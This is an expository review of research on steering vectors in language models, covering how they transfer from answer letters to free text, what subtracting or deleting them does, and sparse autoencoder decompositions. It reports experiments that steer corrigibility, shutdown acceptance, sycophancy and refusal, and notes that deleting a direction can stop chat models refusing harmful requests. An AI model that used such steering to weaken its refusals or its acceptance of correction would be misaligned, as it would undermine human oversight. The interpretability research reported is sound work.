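| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

(Despite its name, a high free-text score for survival instinct means that the model accepts being switched off.)

On multiple-choice questions, subtracting the vector lowered all seven probabilities and adding it raised five. In the larger model, adding it raised six. The vectors also added to the effect of written instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised the larger model's probability from 0.57 to 0.79, the vector alone raised it to 0.83, and both together raised it to 0.93.

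### From letters to free text

The free-text questions offered no options, so a vector that only favoured "A" would not have helped there, but adding the vector raised six of the seven scores. Which vectors worked also depended on the kind of test. The myopia vector slightly lowered the probability of the matching letter but raised the free-text score from 1.65 to 4.38. The refusal vector had a clear effect on the letters and none on free text. A vector made of letter preferences would not produce this pattern, though some of the smaller differences may be noise, since there were 50 prompts per behaviour and a language model judged the answers.

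The transfer to free text doesn't rule out a preference for certain wording. An option such as "Yes, I consent to this change" is corrigible, but it also sounds agreeable and opens with "Yes". A vector that favoured such openings would also raise the corrigibility score in free text, and the experiments didn't control for this.

Panickssery and colleagues also measured how closely the activation at each token of ordinary text aligned with a vector. In a reply to a hacking request, "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against" aligned with the refusal vector, while "hack into your friend's Instagram account" aligned with the opposite direction. In an answer about cake, "just a small one now" aligned with the myopia vector. The model's activations seem to move along these directions when the behaviour appears in the text, which is part of what the concept reading requires. But phrases that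 express a behaviour also contain words typical of it, so these results are consistent with both readings.

The vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and worked better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17 of 32. As with function vectors, this drop is some evidence that the vector doesn't act directly on word scores. However, the drop could also occur because activations are larger in later layers, which would make the vector too small in comparison to have much effect.

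*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), a recent replication, found less transfer to free text. Raj tested the same seven behaviours on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing each coefficient to limit the damage to general abilities. On new multiple-choice questions, the vectors shifted the probability of the matching answer by an average of 12 percentage points in the intended direction. Raj also built control vectors from the same pairs after reversing each pair with a probability of one half, and these had almost no effect. The vectors therefore depend on which answer in each pair shows the behaviour. But the random reversals also scramble any wording that goes with that answer, so this control can't separate the behaviour from the wording.

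A language model rated free-text answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average score from 2.29 to 1.35 and adding it raised the score to 2.77, as intended. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score, to 2.51. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. In both studies, adding the refusal vector failed to increase refusals in free text, although it worked well on answer letters in Llama 2.

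### The argument over fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on the same questions, training it to choose the letter of the answer that matched the behaviour. This raised the free-text score more than adding the vector did for five of the seven behaviours. The corrigibility score, for example, was 6.49 with fine-tuning and 4.70 with the vector. Both methods can evidently teach a model a behaviour from answer letters.

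Sycophancy was an exception. The fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic letter on only 44 per cent of new multiple-choice questions, so the training had not worked even in its own format. The team therefore had weak grounds for describing the fall in the model's free-text score, from 0.58 to 0, as a failure to generalise from multiple choice.

An earlier version of this comparison had already caused a dispute when the researchers posted it online. In that version, fine-tuning achieved more than 95 per cent accuracy on new multiple-choice questions. It raised the share of sycophantic free-text answers from 8 to 12.5 per cent, while the vector raised it to 22 per cent and both together raised it to 32.5 per cent. The researchers concluded that the vector beat fine-tuning on the same data and that the effects of the two methods added up.

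Readers replied that the aim was to reduce sycophancy, and the data showed no benefit from adding steering to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning against sycophancy reduced it to 2 per cent, subtracting the vector reduced it to 1 per cent, and doing both gave 2 per cent. One of the researchers answered that he had predicted only that the methods would combine, and that the test could not show this because each method alone already brought sycophancy close to zero. The comparison also measured how well fine-tuning on answer letters carries over to free text, so training directly on free-text answers might have done much better.

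The researchers also argued on theoretical grounds that once a model always picks the right letter, fine-tuning has nothing more to learn from the question, but the vector still records how the model's state after one letter differs from its state after the other. A reader suggested that some of steering's advantage might come from weighting every pair equally, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. Fine-tuning with adjusted weights would test this. The dispute leaves open whether steering is the better method, but it doesn't affect the finding that vectors built from answer letters can change free text.

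### Forty datasets

Averages can hide inputs on which a vector fails, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, mostly about personality traits and opinions, with Llama 2 7B Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat. In every dataset, they randomised which answer letter corresponded to the behaviour. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", they also randomised which of those corresponded to it.

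They subtracted the logit of the other letter from the logit of the matching letter at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the differences. The slope of this line is the "steerability". For example, if the difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the steerability is 1. The steerability is negative if steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, the vector steered almost half of the questions the wrong way. Some datasets, including myopic reward, had two separate clusters of questions, and in some of these one cluster had negative steerability. A vector that only favoured "A" would produce much the same pattern, because it would steer the right way on the half of the questions where A is the answer that matches the behaviour and the wrong way on the other half.

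The answer letters did affect how well steering worked. For one dataset on corrigibility, steering worked better when B was the matching answer, and for one on self-awareness it worked better when A was. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" options, the vectors generally worked better towards "Yes". These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. This bias differs from language models' known preference for certain letters regardless of the question, because it concerns how far the vector moves the model.

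It is not clear how a letter bias can survive balanced examples. The letters may not cancel exactly. If pairs with A as the matching answer contribute (3, 2) and pairs with B contribute (−1, 2), an even mix averages to (1, 2), where the 1 is a remaining preference for A. Or the vector may contain no letter preference, but later layers may respond to it more readily when it supports one letter than when it supports the other. It isn't clear from Tan and colleagues' data which explanation is right. In either case, randomising the letters is necessary but does not guarantee that the vector's effect is free of letter bias.

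The team also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the question, and applied vectors built without them. Datasets that steered well without the instructions mostly steered well with them, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the average effect was smaller. The same datasets also tended to be steerable in both models (0.77), so steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback in practice, because people usually want a vector to produce behaviour the model doesn't already show.

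All of these changed prompts still ended in a choice between two letters, so any bias a vector had towards one letter would have carried over to them. This test therefore covers changes in instructions but not in format.

### The answer the model already prefers

Even when the answer letters are balanced, correctness may be confounded with the model's existing preference, because models already give the correct answer a higher probability on many questions. To separate the two, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector from correct minus incorrect answers. They applied it unchanged to questions where a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model already preferred the correct answer and to questions where it preferred the wrong one. On both social-bias and safety questions, steering gave the larger probability increase to whichever answer the model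 already preferred.

Reversing this relationship in the training examples had a similar effect. The team built one vector from 80 pairs in which the correct answer was more likely than the incorrect one, and another from 80 pairs in which it was less likely. They calculated both vectors as correct minus incorrect, but in a two-dimensional projection the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The projection may exaggerate the difference because it discards every other dimension.

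Such a vector strengthens whatever preference the model already has. It fits neither reading, because it neither represents correctness nor favours a particular token. If some of Tan and colleagues' vectors worked this way, they would also steer many questions in the wrong direction, but nobody has tested this on their datasets.

### One concept in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* tests whether the vector that best changes a model's output for a relation between words is also the one that stays the same across formats. It covers seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each relation appears as worked examples in English, worked examples in French, and English multiple-choice questions.

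The team built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads. For function vectors, they chose heads by their effect on the answer, as Todd and colleagues had. For what they call concept vectors, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and scored each head by how similar its outputs were for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. For example, a head scores well if its output on French antonyms is closer to its output on multiple-choice antonyms than to its output on French plurals.

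The two methods picked mostly different heads, although both kinds occurred in similar layers. In every model, the methods shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top twenty. For the same relation, function vectors from worked examples were almost orthogonal to those from multiple choice. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 even when the relations differed. They clustered by format even when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters, so the letters alone don't explain the clustering. The concept vectors clustered by relation, though some trace of the format remained.

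To compare their effects, the team used prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. After "salty", the unsteered Llama gave 49 per cent probability to the start of its French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the team added an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
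|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French examples | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet". The one from multiple-choice examples favoured the bracket that comes before an answer letter, so those examples clearly taught a format. Function vectors from Spanish examples pushed the models towards French words almost as strongly as those from French examples. The vectors therefore seem to carry a general signal for foreign words or translation rather than a list of words from one language.

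The concept vectors are stable partly because the team chose heads that behaved alike across these formats. A test in Spanish is more convincing. Its prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, and concept vectors from English antonyms steered the model towards the Spanish antonym. A fixed preference for English words can't explain that result. The tool-calling experiments couldn't test for such a preference because the names stayed in English.

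Unlike function vectors, however, the concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already contained but could not introduce one. Patching head outputs from one format into another again identified function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. So the heads with the most stable representation of a relation are apparently not the ones that normally produce the answer. They may detect the relation for other heads to act on, or they may be a redundant backup, but the experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

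### Writing the contrasts automatically

Building vectors from free text avoids answer letters. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) appended full correct and incorrect answers to each question and took the activations at the last token. The difference in means still gave the best free-text steering on most datasets. But free text has no single position that corresponds to the answer letter, so *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers the position just before the response, the response's last token, and an average over all the response's tokens.

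Wang and colleagues replaced responses with clues from a word-guessing game. To build a vector that replaces "treasury" with "bank", they gave the model two lists of clues. Both lists began with "money" and "finance", but the "bank" list continued with "teller" and "account", and the "treasury" list with "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues fix the topic, and the others separate the two words. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Filters then removed pairs in which a list contained the answer or a close synonym, the lengths differed by more than two tokens, or another check failed. About 130 pairs remained.

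On Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 2 how clearly each completion shifted to the target word. Over 15 target words, the vectors scored 1.28 on sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 on sentences that suggested the source word and 0.18 on unrelated ones. Vectors made from the model's input embeddings scored only 0.43 on sentences that already suggested the target, and they damaged fluency much more. A word preference could also explain this selectivity, because raising the model's score for "bank" by a constant amount would matter mainly where "bank" was already a plausible next word. One of the filters may also favour word preferences, because it keeps only lists that a classifier can tell apart in the final layer, where activations largely reflect the word the model is about to write.

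The results on behaviours are more informative. The team built a refusal vector from clues for "refusal" as opposed to "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and an honesty vector in the same way. Neither used questions, answer letters or sample responses. On harmful requests, the refusal vector raised the score from 0.46 to 1.66, while contrastive activation addition raised it to 1.36. On harmless requests, where refusing would be a mistake, the refusal vector scored 0.28 and contrastive activation addition scored 0.58. The honesty vector had a similar advantage. An answer format can't explain these effects, because the clue prompts and the replies had no format in common. Word associations could still explain them, since clues that suggest "refusal" may also make phrases such as "I cannot" more likely. Wang and colleagues chose the source words for these tests by hand and describe the results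 as preliminary.

### What transfer can show

Transfer to a new format rules out explanations that depend on the old one. The free-text results for Llama 2 rule out a vector that only promotes answer letters, and the Spanish antonyms rule out one that only promotes a fixed list of English words. A more general test of whether steering vectors only shift word preferences has to use a new setting that requires different output words, and most transfer tests don't.

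Successful transfer also doesn't imply that vectors from different formats or datasets share a direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a vector in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 worked on other datasets but didn't align with the vectors built from those datasets. In a Qwen model, vectors from different datasets aligned moderately but had little effect.

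Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that transfer depended on how naturally a trait fitted the new task, so a vector may fail because the task offers little opportunity to express the trait. The model may also represent the concept in a form that the vector does not capture. For example, patching function-vector heads from multiple choice into English examples helped restore the right answer, even though the vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal.

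## Does subtracting a vector do the opposite of adding it?

Subtracting a steering vector replaces h with h − αv. Researchers often try this after a vector has worked with a positive coefficient, as Panickssery and colleagues did with Llama 2, and take a reversed effect as a sign that the vector captures the behaviour. The test does address one rival explanation, that the vector changes the behaviour only by disturbing the model. A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model, which may then refuse less or invent more facts simply because it is working badly. If v and −v change a behaviour in the same way, general disturbance is the likelier cause.

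Both kinds of effect can occur together. If f(α) is the score for a behaviour at coefficient α, the change splits into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that both signs share:

reversing part = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

shared part = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0)

In Raj's free-text tests, which used a scale from 0 to 4, the sycophancy scores have a reversing part of 0.71 and a shared part of −0.23. The two parts are 0.13 and −0.24 for refusal, and 0 and 0.22 for hallucination. The shared change is about the same size for all three behaviours, and only sycophancy has a reversing part that clearly exceeds it. (Raj chose the positive and negative coefficients separately, so the split is approximate.)

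Raj also had to drop 12 of the 288 sets of answers before scoring because at least one answer in each never ended, so the scores leave out the clearest cases of disturbance. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven after subtracting the refusal vector and five after adding the hallucination vector.

### Word preferences reverse too

A vector that only shifts word scores reverses exactly when subtracted, so a clean reversal doesn't favour the concept reading. After the last layer, subtracting the vector gives the logits Wu − αWv, so each token's logit changes by the same amount as it would under addition, but in the opposite direction. Suppose "kind", "tall" and "cruel" each have a probability of one third, and a vector changes their logits by +2, 0 and −2. Adding it raises "kind" to 87 per cent and lowers "cruel" to 2 per cent, and subtracting it swaps those two figures.

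The same example shows that when adding and subtracting a vector have the same effect, this does not necessarily mean that the vector has disrupted the model. The probability of "tall" falls from 33 to 12 per cent in both cases, although the model is not disrupted. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a simplified model in which the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak as the coefficient increases and then falls. If a token's peak is near a coefficient of zero, the token becomes less likely whether the vector is added or subtracted.

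When steering is weak, changing the sign of α reverses the effect whatever the direction represents, because almost any smooth response is close to a straight line over a short enough range, f(α) ≈ f(0) + sα. This holds even for a random vector, though its slope s is usually small. But in the same simplified model, both signs harm predictions equally at first, because the average prediction error has zero slope at α = 0 and grows with α². The study also found this U-shape in real language models.

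The study also proves that under very strong steering, a transformer's logits stop depending on the prompt and approach those obtained by normalising and unembedding v or −v alone. Even a vector from a middle layer then produces a fixed list of word scores, and changing its sign roughly reverses the ranking. At a coefficient of 200, vectors for joy favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter". The list for lying included "thieves" but also "truth", so the highest-scoring words can include the opposite of the concept.

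### Comparing with other directions

If subtracting a vector reverses the effect of adding it, that mainly shows that the slope of the response to steering is not zero. To find out whether that is unusual, researchers compare the vector with random ones of the same length. A single random vector is a poor baseline because it can have an effect of its own, which can change whether adding or subtracting the learned vector looks stronger. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. At one strength, a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, adding the learned one raised the measure by 23.7 points and subtracting it lowered the measure by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4.

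Reporting only the average effect of many random vectors can also mislead, because a random vector is as likely to push a behaviour up as down, so large effects can cancel. Raj tested 20 random directions at each of 109 settings and found an average effect near zero, compared with 0.124 for the steering vectors. Comparing the steering vector's effect with the spread of the controls' effects is more informative. For one type of control, the steering vector beat almost all the alternatives at 72.5 per cent of the settings.

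Raj also scaled random vectors until they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector did. Their average effect was still near zero, so the usual random vectors don't fail merely because they barely change the model's output.

A vector can still outperform random ones without being specific to its concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested a function vector for the past tense in a Qwen model and one for Spanish translation in a Llama model. Both were far longer than the activation changes that ordinary prompts produce, so the researchers compared them with four other directions of the same length. They scored each direction by how far it moved the model towards the right answer, with 1 equal to the effect of copying in the final-token activations from a correct prompt at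 the chosen layer and every later one.

In Llama, the translation vector scored 0.82 and none of the others scored above 0.09. In Qwen, the past-tense vector scored 0.54, higher than a random vector (0.18) but lower than the other three directions, which scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Two of those three came from correct and shuffled examples of the same task, so their high scores are less surprising, but the third was the function vector for a different task. The Qwen vector's effect therefore depends on some kind of structure that a random vector lacks, but not on representing the past tense in particular.

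Comparing a vector with its closest rival is a stricter test. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered models along a direction for whether a user wants feedback. That direction might have been one for giving feedback instead, so the researchers fitted a second direction to the models' replies alone. Its cosine similarity to the first was only 0.09 to 0.13, compared with up to 0.09 for random vectors. The low similarity alone doesn't show that the two directions have different effects, since nearly orthogonal vectors can still act alike.

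### What takes the behaviour's place

Once comparisons have made general disturbance unlikely, the text the model writes under −v is useful evidence. If it expresses the opposite idea in new words that suit each prompt, a fixed list of word scores is a poor explanation. If the old words merely disappear, the vector could capture a concept or only shift word preferences. Incoherent text suggests that the coefficient is too large. A rise in opposite words can also be misleading. Suppose "kind", "tall" and "cruel" are the only possible next words and are equally likely, and v raises the logit of "kind" by 2 without changing the others. Subtracting v cuts "kind" from 33 to 6 per cent and raises each of the others to 47. Because "tall" rises as much as "cruel", the rise in "cruel" does not show that −v represents cruelty.

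Many experiments can't distinguish these outcomes. When a test compares only two answer letters, making one less likely makes the other relatively more likely, so even a model that no longer follows the question appears to choose the opposite. Ratings of free-text answers have a similar weakness, because a sycophancy score of 0 could mean that the model disagreed with the user or that it changed the subject. Some concepts, such as weddings, have no opposite, so subtraction can only be expected to remove them. Xu's reversed analogy vector removed the words typical of analogies, and no stronger effect could be expected, because a literal explanation is just an explanation without an analogy.

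Subtracting a vector can also have a weaker effect than adding it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered a Gemma model along a direction for whether a gambling result is final or still only on paper. Without steering, the model labelled 14.0 per cent of cases as final. Adding the vector raised this to 19.8 per cent and subtracting it lowered it to 12.0. The log-odds rose by 0.42 and fell by 0.18, so the low starting rate does not seem to fully explain the difference. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the vector seems to have shifted a preference between labels without improving the model's judgement. Steering had no consistent effect on how much the model wagered.

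Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but swapped which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new assignment. If the vector represented the right answer independently of its label, the steering effect should have reversed too, but it didn't, and part of it stayed with the original label. This is better evidence that the vector shifts token preferences than reversing its sign could provide.

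The result of subtracting a contrastive vector is also hard to interpret, because the vector is already built from a pair of opposites. Subtracting "Love" minus "Hate" is the same as adding "Hate" minus "Love", which is a steering vector for hate. If subtraction works, both words make usable vectors, but the model may not have a single scale running from hate to love.

It isn't clear that subtracting a second word helps. Turner and colleagues wrote that pairing two additions works better than using one, but a reader commenting on their GPT-2-XL experiments tested this blind on the "Love" vector, with and without "Hate", at a coefficient of 5. The reader judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, a split that chance would often produce, and judged each more coherent 13 times. One author replied that pairs had worked better in early tests, but that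 the evidence probably hadn't come from this pair. Subtracting "Hate" may therefore do little even if adding it does a lot. Testing each word alone, both added and subtracted, would show whether the two words share a scale.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Subtracting a vector can have the opposite effect to adding it on average, even if both have the wrong effect on some inputs. Tan and colleagues had found many such inputs, and Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. Adding the vector moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. If the response is roughly linear, subtracting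 the vector moves the model towards the intended answer on those same questions, and the averages still show a reversal.

The team first tested whether better prompts would help by comparing seven types. Four ended with the matching or non-matching answer and added an instruction, five worked examples, both or neither. The other three stopped before the answer and used instructions, examples or both to create the contrast. All seven had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, because repeated vectors from a single prompt type had similarities above 0.99 when built from 200 or more examples.

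Reliability depended more on how consistent the examples were. For each pair, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between that pair's activation difference and the final steering vector. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.95 to it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and each similarity is only 0.32. Datasets with high similarities had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering shifted the answer the wrong way.

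Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped less along the vector. They measured this by dividing the distance between the two groups by the spread within them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between steering success and the size of the difference between positive and negative examples. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because two averages can be far apart while the individual examples still overlap.

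Consistent examples don't show whether a vector captures a concept or a word preference. If every positive answer contains "Yes", the differences will agree closely, but the vector may represent only that word. Inconsistent examples are equally hard to interpret. The second entry in the example above could be the answer letter, which varies from pair to pair and can obscure a behaviour that the model represents well. The extended version of the work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that no single direction can approximate. That would explain the results, but so would an unrelated difference between the examples.

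### Heads that detect a concept and suppress it

Some vectors reverse reliably but have the wrong sign. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. For each head, they took the difference in mean output between texts with and without the concept. They kept the vectors that separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness). The AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

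For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the team selected three vectors that detected the concept but suppressed it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often as the coefficient rose. Braun and colleagues studied a different kind of failure, which affected some inputs and came mostly from vectors that separated the examples poorly. Because the team picked the clearest cases, the 45 vectors are evidence that inversion occurs but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

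To see where the reversal happens, Torop and colleagues added each vector and recorded the response of later heads that also detected the concept. They took this measurement at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Ordinary vectors mostly made these heads respond as if the concept were present, while inverted vectors made them respond as if it were absent. The average response separated the 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81 per cent of them correctly.

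The reversal therefore begins inside the network and isn't a by-product of the generated text. Torop and colleagues treat the later heads' response as a way to diagnose inversion, not as its cause. One possible cause, which the study doesn't test, is that the vectors come from texts that already contain the answer, while steering acts before the model gives one. A head that discourages repeating what the text has just expressed would then detect the concept and suppress it.

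Inversion affects inference-time intervention, a method that steers many heads at once with the same sign. In Gemma, the truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. Standard steering to increase the score left it at 0.71, and steering to reduce it raised it to 0.75. After the researchers flipped the sign of the heads that their measure identified as inverted, steering to increase the score brought it to 0.82, and steering to reduce it brought it to 0.65. Flipping improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent.

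An inverted vector shows that, unexpectedly, one of the two claims behind the concept reading can be true while the other is false. The activations move along the vector when the concept is present, and later layers respond to the vector, but adding it doesn't have the same effect as a real occurrence of the concept.

### Features without a negative side

Researchers have tried to break steering vectors down into sparse autoencoder features, which should also reveal what −v contains. The trouble is that a standard autoencoder computes its feature activations as

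f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

where a is the model's activation vector, W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and σ turns negative values into zero. A feature can be present to some degree or absent, but never negative. A difference in means has no such restriction, because features that are stronger in the negative examples enter it with a minus sign.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a corrigibility vector from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the features active on corrigible or non-corrigible examples, 51.2 per cent were more active on the non-corrigible ones. When features have a negative component in the vector, the autoencoder sets their activation to zero, as if they were irrelevant.

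Reversing a vector can also change which features an autoencoder lists as part of it. Feature 14004 was active on non-corrigible prompts, so the corrigibility vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 to that of 14004. A vector that points away from 14004 therefore points towards 3517, and the autoencoder listed 3517 as part of the vector. Reversing the vector would replace 3517 with 14004 in the list, not just change the signs.

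The offsets cause a separate problem because they compensate for a large component that all ordinary activations share, and subtracting one set of examples from another removes that component. When Mayne and colleagues fed the autoencoder a vector of zeros, its strongest feature, number 4888, had an activation of 89.06, compared with 95.04 for the corrigibility vector. Most of the other top features were also the same, so most of what appeared to be in the steering vector came from the autoencoder's own offsets. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing component. The team suggested decomposing each example's activations before subtracting, which would allow negative values, but left testing this for later work.

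In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) changed the autoencoder instead. A common design keeps only the k largest activations, so with k = 1 it would turn (3, −5, 1) into (3, 0, 0). Their design keeps the k activations furthest from zero, which gives (0, −5, 0). A single feature can then represent both ends of a contrast. For example, one feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, they reported that their design gave more accurate reconstructions than standard designs, and that it steered as well as the difference in means, or sometimes better.

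*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did not reproduce the improvement in reconstruction in a later test. The new design reconstructed activations less accurately than the standard one in both the small language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and the paper suggested that differences in training might be responsible. It is therefore still uncertain how well either kind of dictionary describes the negative side of a steering vector. If −v matches no feature, the model may have no concept there, or the autoencoder may have been unable to represent it.

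## What happens when the direction is deleted from the model's own activations?

Adding or subtracting a steering vector shows how a model responds when its activations are shifted along a direction. Deleting the direction tests more directly whether the unsteered model relies on it. If a model judges film reviews partly by how far its activations lie along a sentiment direction, deleting that direction should make its judgements worse.

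Subtraction takes the same αv from every activation, but directional ablation takes away however much of the component is there, so all inputs end up with the same component. (Out-projection edits the steering vector in this way and leaves the activations alone.) In its general form, ablation sets the component to a chosen value c:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂ + c v̂

Here v̂ is again the steering vector scaled to length 1. Setting c = 0 gives zero ablation. In mean ablation, c is the average component over a set of texts. With either method, later layers can no longer use the component to distinguish one text from another. Researchers can also take c from a different input, as in the tool-calling experiments, so that the component carries information about that input instead of the current one. This is activation patching along one direction.

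### The trouble with zero

Suppose the component along a sentiment direction is 5 for positive reviews and 3 for negative ones. With equal numbers of each, it averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to 4 erases the difference and moves each review by only 1. Setting it to 0 also erases the difference, but moves the reviews by 3 or 5, to a value four standard deviations below the average. If later layers treat low values as negative, every review now looks extremely negative, so the model gets all the negative reviews right and all the positive ones wrong. Its accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as if it had lost the information and were guessing.

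*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these interventions on one scale. It pairs each text with a partner of the opposite class. A dose of +1 leaves the component at its own value, 0 puts it halfway between the two texts' values, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −4 for a positive review, which reverses the signal, and +4 for a negative one, which exaggerates it. Mean ablation is a dose of 0 for both. The paper studies single neurons and similar directions taken from the weights, but the arithmetic is the same for a steering vector.

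Deleting a random direction, the usual control, doesn't reveal this problem. Activations tend to have only a small component along a random direction, so setting it to zero barely moves them. A better control would be an unrelated direction with an equally large average component.

### Losing a word or losing information

If a steering vector only shifts word preferences, deleting its direction should remove some of the model's wording and affect little else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports this kind of loss in the language model Minerva-7B. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, deleting the direction of the correct token removed the right name from 99 answers, while deleting a random direction removed it from 3. The model still produced the right sentence apart from the name.

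If a steering vector captures a concept, deleting its direction should make the model lose information about that concept. The model should then misunderstand text about the concept and answer questions about it wrongly, even when the answers use unrelated words. The most useful experiments therefore delete the direction where the model reads the text but not where it answers. Deletion can also stop chat models from refusing harmful requests, but refusals tend to use similar wording, so either a lost concept or a shifted word preference could explain that result.

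### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) came close to this design in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They learned a sentiment direction from made-up film reviews that differed only in a few positive or negative words. They then tested it in Pythia-2.8B on real one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, each followed by "Review Sentiment:". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent.

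Deleting the direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62 per cent (guessing would give 50 per cent). It also cut the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 71 per cent. Deleting random directions changed both measures by less than 1 per cent. Deleting the direction at every token included the final position, so it could have worked partly by making "positive" or "negative" harder for the model to output.

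Deleting the direction only at commas still lowered accuracy to 82 per cent and the logit gap by 18 per cent. A comma has no sentiment, but the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding clause there. The activations at the commas depend only on the text up to that point, so they can't be affected by the question, which comes after the review. Deleting the direction at a comma also doesn't directly change the scores of the answer words at the final position. The model must therefore have used what it had stored at the commas to judge the review, which favours the concept reading. However, it could have stored an expectation about the next words in the review, since a comma after praise often precedes more praise.

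To check whether the damage arose only because zero is an extreme value, the team also replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 per cent and the logit gap by 17 per cent, nearly the same as after deleting the one direction. The damage at the commas therefore doesn't depend on an extreme value, and most of the useful sentiment information there seems to lie along that direction.

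The direction also responds to more than individual words. In GPT-2 Small, the team measured the activations' component along the direction at negative words that the context reverses, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, this component changed sign in 96 per cent of 27 examples. If the direction only tracked the presence of negative words, the component would have kept its sign.

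Other experiments suggest that models also use punctuation this way outside reviews. In short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, Pythia-2.8B had to predict whether a named person would feel "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. Replacing the values that attention heads read at the commas with those from a story with the opposite preferences reduced the logit gap by 37 per cent. Doing the same for the words before the commas reduced it by 38 per cent. When the team inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases they ended. These swaps changed the values in all directions, so they show where the model stores the information but not whether it lies along the sentiment direction.

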